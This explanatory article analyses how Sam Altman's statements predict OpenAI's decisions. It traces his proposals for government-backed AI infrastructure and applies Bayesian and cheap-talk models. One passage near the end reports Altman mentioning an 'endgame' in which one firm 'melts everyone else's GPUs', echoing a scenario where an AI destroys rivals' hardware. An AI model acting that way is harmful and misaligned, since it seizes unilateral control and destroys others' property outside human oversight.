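# Sam Altman's calls for government-backed AI projects, and how well a lab leader's words predict company decisions

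## Who decides at OpenAI, and what it means for a statement to predict a decision

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. For years he has told governments what they should do about artificial intelligence (AI), including what to fund, and has told the public what OpenAI is about to build. People who invest in the company, regulate it or compete with it have reason to study these remarks for signs of what it will do next. How much they can learn depends partly on how much control Altman has over OpenAI's decisions, and partly on how differently he would talk if the company had other plans.

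Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research and products on a larger scale. Since 28 October 2025, the nonprofit has been the OpenAI Foundation and the business has been OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests.

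According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group when the change took effect, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. New funding has since changed those shares. Microsoft put its stake at about 25% in its annual report for the year to June 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026).

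### Who can make or block a decision

Altman runs the company and sits on both boards, but he has no block of votes. When OpenAI restructured, he held no shares in it and drew a salary of $76,000, according to the Sunday Times' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*. In 2023 the board dismissed him, then took him back within days, which suggests that the directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out.

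Formally, the Foundation controls the Group. It appoints every director of the Group and can replace them. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) lists steps the Group cannot take without the Foundation's written approval, including changing its mission, selling the bulk of its assets and, with some exceptions, issuing shares that vote in board elections. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Data-centre contracts, prices and advertising are not on the approval list, so those decisions rest mostly with management and the Group's own board.

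Observers disagree about how much the Foundation's control matters in practice, because most of the same people sit on both boards. Bret Taylor chairs both, and when the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY joined in July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that they would serve on both. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", since he saw no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that fought the original restructuring plan, is less critical. It still considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. It also points out that although only the Foundation can hire the Group's directors, others can also fire them.

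Microsoft used to have something close to a veto over OpenAI's fundraising. Their 2019 partnership restricted how OpenAI could raise capital, and Fortune (2025) reported that the October 2025 agreement lifted the restriction. Microsoft loosened its hold further the following April (Microsoft, 2026). Its licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft still has leverage as a large shareholder and a very large supplier. It booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and at the end of that year OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion.

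Other investors influence OpenAI's decisions by attaching conditions to their money. At the end of 2024, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to restructure because investors wanted to back it but, at the scale it now needed, required conventional shares. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, reportedly made $22.5 billion in funding conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

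Lenders and suppliers can exert power more simply, by refusing to do business with OpenAI. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook, cited in om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), put OpenAI's infrastructure obligations to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon above $1.15 trillion, against annualized revenue of roughly $25 billion. A company in that position needs others to extend credit and deliver compute, the computing capacity that AI models run on, before it can carry out the plans it announces.

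Regulators have also changed one of OpenAI's plans. The company first proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped that feature after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. California must still get 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

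So Altman's statements should predict decisions best where management can act alone, as with a product launch or a price. They should be less reliable where the plan needs a trillion dollars of other people's money, and least reliable where a government has to act.

### Four kinds of statement

Altman's public remarks fall into four kinds, and a different later fact bears out each.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. In November 2025 Altman predicted that OpenAI's revenue would grow steeply, as Fortune reported. Later accounts can test that only loosely, because "steeply" specifies no number or date. OpenAI was on course for a $20 billion annual revenue rate at the end of 2025 and had reached about $25 billion by the following spring. A supporter can call that steep, but a critic can answer that OpenAI missed several of its own monthly targets in the same period, according to the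 Wall Street Journal.

An intention is what the firm plans or would like to do. In October 2025, for example, Altman said he would eventually like OpenAI to add one gigawatt of compute every week (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). At the going price of more than $40 billion per gigawatt, that would cost over $2 trillion a year. The statement would be fully confirmed if OpenAI added working capacity at that pace. Orders for chips and power would at least show that the firm was trying.

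A proposal is a statement about what somebody else should do. After talk of a government "backstop" for AI spending had caused trouble for OpenAI, Altman wrote on X that "governments should not pick winners or losers," according to ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light*. OpenAI cannot carry out this proposal itself, because the decision belongs to the government. Readers can check whether the government took the advice and whether OpenAI acted as if it believed it, for instance by turning down favours of the kind Altman opposed.

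A commitment is something the firm binds itself to do, and a speaker's use of the word doesn't reliably show that one exists. Altman said on the same October 2025 livestream that OpenAI was committed to developing 30 gigawatts for $1.4 trillion. Whether OpenAI was bound to do this or only intended to depends on who signed the contracts, for how much, and what OpenAI owes if it withdraws. The California memorandum is an example of a binding commitment. Neither party can end it without the other's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

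Signed commitments of that sort can be checked almost mechanically, though their wording can leave room for argument about whether the firm kept them. Delaware required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the Group's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and made him only a non-voting observer at the Group. This met Delaware's condition weeks before the deadline. California's version calls for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and a new appointee arguably does not count.

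### What state backing can mean

Many of Altman's proposals concern state-backed AI projects, meaning those that a government funds, guarantees, owns, buys from or coordinates. These arrangements are very different, and a headline about a company wanting "government support" leaves out who loses money if the project fails, which is what matters most to a taxpayer.

| Form | What the government does | Who bears the loss |
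|---|---|---|
| Grant | Gives money and asks for no repayment | Taxpayers lose the grant; investors lose whatever they added |
| Loan guarantee (backstop) | Promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot | Shareholders first, then taxpayers; lenders lose only on the part without a guarantee |
| Tax credit | Collects less tax from firms that build or invest | Taxpayers forgo the revenue; investors carry the rest of the risk |
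| Purchase contract | Agrees to buy compute or services | Investors, if the firm fails to deliver; taxpayers, if they prepaid or the price proves too high |
| Public ownership | Builds and owns the facility | Taxpayers, for all of it |
| Equity stake | Holds shares in the company | Taxpayers alongside other shareholders, up to what they paid |
| Faster permits | Shortens or waives reviews | Investors bear the financial loss; neighbours bear any harm a fuller review would have caught |
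| International body | Pools money or sets rules with other states | Member states in proportion to what they put in; nobody, if the body only sets rules |

The loan guarantee needs the most care because it can look free. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre and the government guarantees 80% of the loan. If the guarantee lowers the interest rate by two percentage points, the company saves $200 million a year, and the treasury pays nothing as long as the company stays solvent. If the company fails and the building and its chips sell for $4 billion, there is a $6 billion shortfall. Shared in proportion, that means taxpayers lose $4.8 billion and the lenders lose $1.2 billion. The company benefited from the first day, but the risk to taxpayers was in no one's budget until the company failed. Defenders of guarantees reasonably reply that a government can charge a fee for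 bearing that risk, which leaves the question of whether the fee is high enough.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A statement predicts a decision if hearing it should change the listener's estimate of what the firm will do. The size of that change depends on two numbers. The base rate, which is the listener's starting estimate, is how often firms in a similar position take the action, whatever their executives say about it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the statement is if the firm will take the action than if it won't. The rate at which firms follow through on statements of a given kind differs from the base rate because it already accounts for the statement, so multiplying it by the likelihood ratio would count the statement twice.

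Take a made-up chief executive who tells an interviewer, "We will list when ready," meaning that the company will sell shares on a stock exchange. Suppose the executive would say this with probability 0.90 if a listing were less than a year away and with probability 0.85 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.85, or about 1.06. Suppose also that, going by similar companies, the listener starts out with a 30% chance of a listing within the year. The rule for combining the two works on odds:

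odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 30% chance is odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.06 gives 0.45, or a probability of 31%. The listener has learned almost nothing, even if the executive is completely honest.

The executive might instead say something more specific, such as "Our board has approved a date." If the executive would volunteer that with probability 0.30 when a listing is near and 0.03 when it is not, the ratio is 10, and hearing it raises the same 30% estimate to 81%. If the executive doesn't say it, the ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.97, or 0.72. With these numbers, the omission lowers the estimate to 24%, a larger change than the stock phrase produced.

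Altman's own remarks on the subject mix the two types. "I assume it will happen someday," he said of a listing in November 2025, and nearly any chief executive of a large private company could say as much in any year. He added that OpenAI had no date in mind and no board decision. That was a claim about the present which he would have been much less likely to make had the board just voted, so it told listeners more. (OpenAI filed for a listing the following June, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).)

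The probabilities in such an exercise are judgments, because nobody can observe the same executive both with a listing on the way and without one. The nearest substitute is a long record of past statements compared with what the speakers' companies then did. Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.06, would have a combined ratio of about 1.8, but the same line in ten interviews is closer to a single piece of evidence.

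### Sincerity, ability and information

People who argue about Altman's statements often conflate three separate questions: whether he means what he says, whether he can make it happen, and whether his saying it helps predict what OpenAI will do.

People argue most heatedly about whether Altman is sincere. Several former OpenAI employees supported Musk's lawsuit against the company in 2025, arguing that Altman could not be trusted to put public safety ahead of profit. On the other hand, Altman has no shares in OpenAI and so lacks one ordinary motive for talking up their price, though much of his wealth is in other technology companies, some of which hope to profit from the AI boom. Someone trying to predict OpenAI's decisions can leave much of this unsettled.

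OpenAI's restructuring shows that a sincere plan may predict only part of the outcome. There is little reason to doubt that OpenAI meant its original plan, since it worked on the change for more than a year and billions of dollars depended on the result. The company got its public benefit corporation and ordinary shares, but the business did not become free of the nonprofit's oversight because two state officials prevented that. A false statement can also be informative. If an executive denies takeover talks only when talks are under way, the denial is a lie, but it reliably indicates that talks are happening.

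In April 2026, Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave an example of the reverse, a remark that was probably sincere but uninformative. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Friar was worried about paying for future computing contracts. She and Altman called the report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can." They very likely were, but they would have wanted the compute whether or not the company could afford it, so their agreement did not address the reported worry about paying for it.

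## What Altman has asked governments to build, fund or own

Altman has put proposals to governments since at least 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit. What he and the company wanted has changed considerably since then, and so has the intended recipient of the money. Short public summaries, including Altman's own, tend to leave out the change in recipient, although it settles much of the argument about whether he has contradicted himself.

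### Approaches to US officials in 2017

Altman's earliest known request was private. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described it in their April 2026 New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* According to Landymore's summary in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials, from 2017 on, that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep the United States level. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." It is unclear whether he wanted a grant, a contract or an investment.

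One official looked into the claim and concluded that Altman was using it as "a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the programme. This weakens Altman's claim but doesn't prove that he invented it. China published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, so he could have heard about something real, though that plan was neither secret nor a crash programme to build AGI. OpenAI eventually turned to private investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

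The same investigation covers another episode from 2017, which insiders called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, then an adviser on policy and ethics, had suggested ways to avoid an AI arms race, such as an international body for cooperation on safety. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed instead that OpenAI raise money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by going along, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone refused. A government that declined to pay would risk a rival buying the technology. Landymore writes that OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

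OpenAI calls this characterisation "ridiculous" and says people only discussed, at a high level, how to encourage cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, so his account calls for some caution. But Hedley's account agrees with Clark's, and the New Yorker reviewed documents from the time, so executives probably took the idea seriously. It is much less clear how far Altman backed it. Brockman reportedly proposed it, and the main evidence about Altman is Hedley's opinion that the prospect of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the prospect of a war between great powers.

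### An inspection agency, 2023

Altman's first major public proposal was for an international agency to oversee the most powerful AI projects, and it involved no money for OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, the agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

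In the same post, they suggested two options. Major governments could set up a project that many existing AI efforts would join, or there could be an agreement to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. The first option is the closest Altman has come in public to proposing a state-run frontier lab. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of an agency the following month. Several governments then set up national AI safety institutes, which had none of the proposed international powers.

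### A chip network for up to $7 trillion, 2024

In early 2024 Altman again sought state money, this time from the United Arab Emirates. In January, Fortune (2024) reported that he hoped to raise billions of dollars for a worldwide network of chip factories, to be run with leading chipmakers. Possible backers included SoftBank and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. By February the investors in the talks included the UAE government, and the reported sum was as much as $7 trillion, which Fortune (2024) calculated was 13 times the previous year's global chip sales.

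This would have made a foreign state an investor, with money at risk if the factories failed. American taxpayers would have paid nothing directly, but the US government still had an interest in who owned such factories. Altman had reportedly met Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's security chief. A commentator quoted by GZERO Media thought the US government would probably be reluctant to accept Emirati involvement, even though it wanted chip plants at home.

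The $7 trillion figure came from unnamed sources, and no fund close to that size has appeared. But the reports were a rather good guide to OpenAI's later choice of partners. When OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre venture a year later, the first investors included SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs.

In the Washington Post in July 2024, Altman suggested tying public money to international rules. One of the models he proposed was a fund that would help countries build computing capacity if they followed "democratic" standards for AI. Many of OpenAI's requests over the next year were similar but far more specific, and most were addressed to the US government.

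### OpenAI's written requests, 2025

OpenAI made its three main requests of 2025 in company documents. Altman signed none of the documents, though he later defended one of the requests in public.

In March, OpenAI wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was gathering advice for a national AI plan. The company pointed out that building data centres takes a lot of capital, particularly for newcomers competing with the largest cloud companies. It supported several remedies that it credited to the Trump administration, including a sovereign wealth fund that would invest in AI infrastructure and "government offtake and guarantees". Offtake is an agreement to buy what a facility produces, in this case compute. OpenAI also backed tax credits, loans and other forms of "credit enhancement", which means anything that makes a borrower safer to lend to.

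The March letter also proposed a "Compact for AI" among US allies and partners. Members would get easier access to capital and supply chains and would agree on common standards for protecting data centres. OpenAI wanted the group to compete with China's AI alliances, so it resembled a trade bloc more than the nuclear-style inspectorate proposed in 2023.

In September OpenAI published a fuller plan, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of the whole US grid, and OpenAI argued that the United States had to catch up. Most of the plan concerned power and permits, but OpenAI also supported "expanding US loan guarantees to allow AI companies to confidently purchase US-made chips", which was close to what Friar would describe two months later.

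The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law, had subsidised the construction of chip factories, but factories also need customers. The reasoning was that an AI company with a government guarantee could borrow more cheaply and commit to larger orders, and chipmakers could then build more plants in the United States knowing they had buyers. OpenAI compared this with public support for shipbuilding and aerospace. The argument is coherent, and the plan could benefit more than the AI industry. But the AI company would be the borrower, so taxpayers could lose money if it failed.

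OpenAI also asked for help that would add little to federal spending. It asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can give chosen customers priority over others, to speed up deliveries of gas turbines, transformers and backup generators for AI infrastructure. Other buyers of the same scarce equipment, such as factories and electric utilities, would then have to wait longer.

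The third document was a letter of 27 October to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. Its author, Christopher Lehane (2025), was OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year and a long list of changes to permits and regulations. These were his main requests for public money:

- An extension of the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to cover their suppliers, grid equipment, the production of AI servers, and AI data centres.
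- Grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially where Chinese competition distorted the market, as in copper, electrical steel and rare earths.
- Federal loans and grants to help build power transmission lines.
- A national reserve of raw materials, modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

Lehane also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and government partners would build secure data centres for defence and intelligence work. He wrote that the government's classified computing systems were short of AI chips.

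### The "backstop" remark and Altman's denial

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke at a Wall Street Journal technology conference about how hard it was to pay for chips. She hoped for an "ecosystem" of banks, private equity and perhaps government. The interviewer asked whether she meant a subsidy. According to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), Friar said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Asked if this was a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." She also said that nothing tangible was under way.

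Friar's reasons for wanting a guarantee were that it would lower the cost of borrowing and raise the "loan to value", the share of a purchase that a company can pay for with debt. If a lender will provide $6 billion towards $10 billion of chips, the company has to find the other $4 billion from its shareholders or its own cash. If a guarantee persuades the lender to provide $8 billion, the company needs only $2 billion, so its owners risk half as much. The public takes on part of the risk that the chips will lose their value before the company has paid for them.

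The reaction was hostile. Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech, Critics Fume* quoted a critic who accused the industry of wanting the government "to prop up the bubble before it bursts". Friar backed away from her remark the same day. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quoted her LinkedIn post: "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point." She said she had meant that American strength in technology would require industrial capacity, with the private sector and government both playing a part.

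The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a government bailout on 6 November. He wrote that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. The administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier instead. Altman posted that he didn't want a bailout after Sacks had ruled one out, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*.

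Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," in a post covered by AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). He said OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. He also said it might make sense for governments to consider "building (and owning) their own AI infrastructure", so long as they also received the gains. He supported the idea of a "strategic national reserve of computing power", and PC Gamer quoted his condition that it should benefit the government, not private companies.

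Altman described three ways the state might still be involved. CIOL (2025), an Indian technology publication, reported that he could imagine governments buying a large amount of computing power, with cheaper finance to build it, and deciding for themselves how to use it. He accepted that the state might be the insurer of last resort against a catastrophe such as a huge cyberattack using AI. He also made an exception for chip factories. Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025) reported that OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for these factories in response to a government call to strengthen the chip supply chain, but had not formally applied for any.

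OpenAI could benefit from the proposal for public compute. In the same post, Altman listed selling compute to others as a possible future business, and a government that wanted a national reserve quickly might buy some of it from OpenAI or its partners. But a reserve that the government built itself would compete with OpenAI for chips and electricity, so his advice was not clearly a bid for revenue.

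### Do the denial and the letter conflict?

Reporters soon noticed Lehane's letter, sent ten days before Altman's post of 6 November. On 7 November, Altman publicly defended the letter's request for a wider tax credit. He wrote that rebuilding American industry would help many companies, "including us", and that the credit was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", the Philippine broadcaster DZRH reported.

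| Subject | Altman's post, 6 November | Lehane's letter, 27 October | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data centres | No government guarantees | A tax credit for AI data centres and server production | Not in wording, since a credit is not a guarantee; taxpayers would still help pay |
| Chip plants and other manufacturers | Guarantees for chip plants are a separate and acceptable case | Grants, loans or guarantees for makers of metals, chip inputs and grid equipment | No |
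| Compute for government | Governments own it and keep the gains | Private investors and government partners build classified data centres | Partly, because Lehane did not propose full public ownership |
| Winners and losers | Governments should not pick them | Help for selected industries, but for no named company | Only if "winners" includes industries |
| Failing companies | No bailout | No request for one | No |

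Altman's denial and Lehane's letter are compatible on loan guarantees, because Altman ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, while Lehane wanted them for manufacturers. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) drew much the same distinction and added that subsidies for suppliers could still benefit AI companies indirectly.

The tax credit, by contrast, would apply to data centres themselves, and it could be worth more than the guarantee that caused the fuss. At the current rate of 35%, the credit on a $10 billion data centre would be $3.5 billion, on the generous assumption that the whole cost qualifies. If the company instead borrowed the full $10 billion and a guarantee cut its interest rate by two percentage points, it would save $200 million a year and take more than 17 years to save $3.5 billion. Taxpayers would also lose the $3.5 billion even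 if the project succeeded, while a guarantee costs them money only if the borrower defaults. If a partner such as Oracle owned the building, the partner would receive the credit, and OpenAI would benefit only if the partner charged it less for compute.

OpenAI's earlier documents are harder to reconcile with the denial. In September the company had supported loan guarantees for AI companies buying chips, which are the largest expense in an AI data centre. I don't think most people hearing "we do not want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" would expect the chips to be an exception, though the statement could be read strictly as leaving room for guarantees on chips or for an industry-wide policy. The March letter also supported credit enhancement in a passage about the cost of data centres.

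Friar may have regretted the word "backstop" when she retracted her remark, but her answer on chips fairly summarized a policy that OpenAI had published about two months before. The company's policy papers were a better guide to what it would ask Washington for than either the remark or the denial.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pressed both sides for answers. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she asked the White House whether it planned any direct or implied backstop for OpenAI. Some of her claims went beyond the evidence. She wrote that Friar had suggested a backstop for data-centre investments, although Friar had been asked about chips. She also wrote that OpenAI wanted guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could support its commercial data centres, but Lehane had mentioned the act in connection with manufacturers and raw materials.

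In a more careful second letter, addressed to Altman, Warren (2026) pointed out that he had declined guarantees for OpenAI but had not rejected them for the AI industry as a whole, and that OpenAI would gain a great deal from industry-wide support. OpenAI's partners had also borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. Altman's wording leaves room for a guarantee on a partner's debt, which could help OpenAI without formally being a guarantee for OpenAI.

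### What Washington set up itself

On 24 November 2025, less than three weeks after Altman suggested that governments own AI infrastructure, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. He told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and national laboratories in a single platform and use it to train AI models for research. Trump compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The following month, OpenAI was one of 24 organisations that signed agreements to collaborate on the mission.

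The programme partly matches what Altman described, because the federal government owns the laboratories and decides what to use them for. But it is for science, and it leaves private companies to develop the leading general-purpose models. The timing is weak evidence that he influenced it, because an order on that scale would normally take longer than three weeks to prepare, and the department had already announced new AI supercomputers in October.

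Other people have asked for something much closer to a state-run frontier lab. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, traces the idea from Silicon Valley to Washington. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised it in a June 2024 manifesto. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

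Altman does not appear to have joined them, or to have called for an AI version of the Apollo programme or of CERN, the European physics laboratory jointly funded by its member states. OpenAI has invoked projects of that scale, though. In March 2025 it asked for a transmission law as ambitious as the one behind the interstate highways, and in September it cited the space programme when arguing for more foreign talent. In both cases the state would provide what AI companies need, and the companies would still build the AI.

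### New Deals, forums and endgames, 2026

OpenAI published its next big policy paper in April 2026, at about the same time as the New Yorker investigation. It dealt with the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and its promoters likened the paper to the New Deal, the US government's economic programme of the 1930s. Its best-known proposal was a public wealth fund. This shifted the emphasis from the industrial requests of 2025, because the public would now receive capital as well as provide it.

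The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded, "No deal," in *OpenAI #16*. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspected an attempt to distract from the New Yorker's allegations against Altman and a report that his finance chief had concerns about the company. That may explain the release date. Magazines normally contact the people they investigate before publishing, so OpenAI would have known that the article was coming. But bad publicity can't explain all of OpenAI's economic proposals, since the company had been sending governments long lists of them for over a year.

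Altman returned to international institutions that summer, calling in June for a body to coordinate AI between countries. Around the end of the month, he argued in the Financial Times for a forum led by the United States. He wrote that labs develop the technology, but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Unlike his 2023 proposal, this one explicitly included American leadership. A forum is also weaker than an inspectorate unless its members give it powers, and a government could join one without letting anyone examine its companies' models.

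He continued the theme in September, telling commerce and technology ministers at a G20 meeting that people "should run the future, not AI," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned at the same event against frightening countries away from AI. Their messages differed, though both of their companies would benefit from wider use of the technology.

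In October, Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in one of them a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the processors that train and run AI models. This resembles a well-known example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI destroys the world's GPUs so that nobody can build a more dangerous AI. Altman was speaking to his staff and presented the three as ideas the industry had discussed, so his remarks are evidence of what he thinks is worth considering and shouldn't be counted as a request to any government.

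### Who would have carried the losses

Altman and OpenAI usually want the state to help with scarce inputs such as money, chips and electricity. They often cite China as the reason for urgency, from the disputed claim of 2017 to the comparison of power grids in 2025. Apart from the brief suggestion of a joint project in 2023, their proposals generally leave the building of frontier AI to companies like OpenAI.

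The intended recipient has changed more. In 2017 it was reportedly OpenAI itself, and in 2024 it was a new chip network for which Altman wanted investors. In 2025 OpenAI mostly asked for support that a whole industry could claim. Since late 2025 Altman has talked more about what the public would own or receive. Some of that shift may reflect what governments were willing to consider, especially after Sacks ruled out a bailout.

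Critics think the public would bear the losses under almost any of these arrangements. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, argued that loans and guarantees for the whole sector would still put taxpayers' money at risk, and that a dominant company such as OpenAI would probably benefit the most. Warren made a similar argument about public losses and private profits. She considers tax credits and loan guarantees useful for industries that matter to the country, but objects to terms that leave the gains with executives and investors.

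Defenders reject the bailout comparison. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, saw no parallel with the banks, because failure is ordinary in the technology industry and no company there is too big to fail. A public-goods argument also supports government backing, most strongly for the grid. A transmission line or a transformer factory remains useful if OpenAI goes bankrupt, and hospitals and households can use the electricity. Computers that a government owns also remain useful, because it can assign them to its own scientists.

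Each side is right about some of the requests. The public-goods argument is much weaker for chips that one company buys with a guaranteed loan, since they lose value quickly and mainly serve that company's customers. In *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, Tom Wheeler (2025) asked what the public should expect in return for its support. Altman had already said that governments should keep the gains from facilities they own, but Lehane attached no comparable condition to the tax credit for private data centres. By July 2026 OpenAI was trying to persuade the Trump administration to become a shareholder, which would at least give the public a claim on the company's profits.

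## What a statement costs the speaker, and which audience it addresses

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make or abandon without losing anything. Altman's 2023 proposal for an international inspection agency was one such statement, and three years later he moved on to a weaker kind of forum. A chief executive's cheap talk still deserves some attention, because a speaker with an interest in the outcome can tell listeners something true, though not in much detail.

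### How much an interested speaker can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A speaker knows a fact that a listener doesn't and makes a statement, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In a simple version from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the fact is a number, t, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants an action, y, that matches t, and loses (y − t)². The speaker wants the action to be higher than t by a fixed amount, b, and loses (y − t − b)². Both know b, which measures how far apart their interests are.

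Suppose the head of an AI company knows how many gigawatts of data centres the company will build, between 0 and 30. A chip supplier wants to prepare for exactly that amount. The executive would prefer the supplier to prepare for 1.5 gigawatts more than that, to be safe. The difference is 1.5/30 of the range, so b = 1/20.

The executive cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the supplier believed every figure, the executive would add 1.5 to the truth. If the supplier learned to subtract 1.5, the executive would add 3, and so on until the supplier could learn nothing from the figures.

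Broad categories can survive, though. Suppose the executive says only "small" or "large", and the supplier prepares for the middle of whichever range the word covers. If the boundary between the words is at c, the supplier responds with c/2 or (c + 1)/2. An executive whose true figure is exactly c must find those two responses equally good, or the boundary would shift. The executive's ideal action, c + b, therefore has to lie halfway between them:

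c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2], which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 1/20, the boundary is at 0.4, or 12 gigawatts. An executive who expects to build slightly less than 12 does slightly better by saying "small", which leads the supplier to prepare for 6. Saying "large" would lead the supplier to prepare for 21, which is more than even the executive wants.

With more categories, the same condition applies at every boundary and makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, the lowest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This must be above zero, so 2N(N − 1)b must be below 1. For b = 1/20, that expression is 0.6 with three ranges and 1.2 with four, so there can be at most three ranges. Their lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15.

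| What the executive says | What the company will build | What the supplier prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 4 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts |
| "Medium" | 4 to 14 gigawatts | 9 gigawatts |
| "Large" | 14 to 30 gigawatts | 22 gigawatts |

Three vague words cut the supplier's expected loss by about 81% compared with hearing nothing. The words are less precise at the top of the scale. "Small" narrows the answer to a range of 4 gigawatts, while "large" narrows it only to a range of 16. So when a speaker is known to prefer big claims, a modest claim from them is more precise than a big one.

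As interests move further apart, fewer categories are possible. Three are possible only if b is below 1/12, which is 2.5 gigawatts in the example, and two only if it is below 1/4, or 7.5 gigawatts. When b reaches 1/4, the boundary at 1/2 − 2b falls to zero and "small" no longer covers anything. The executive would say "large" whatever the truth was, much as every job applicant claims to be a good worker, and the supplier would learn nothing.

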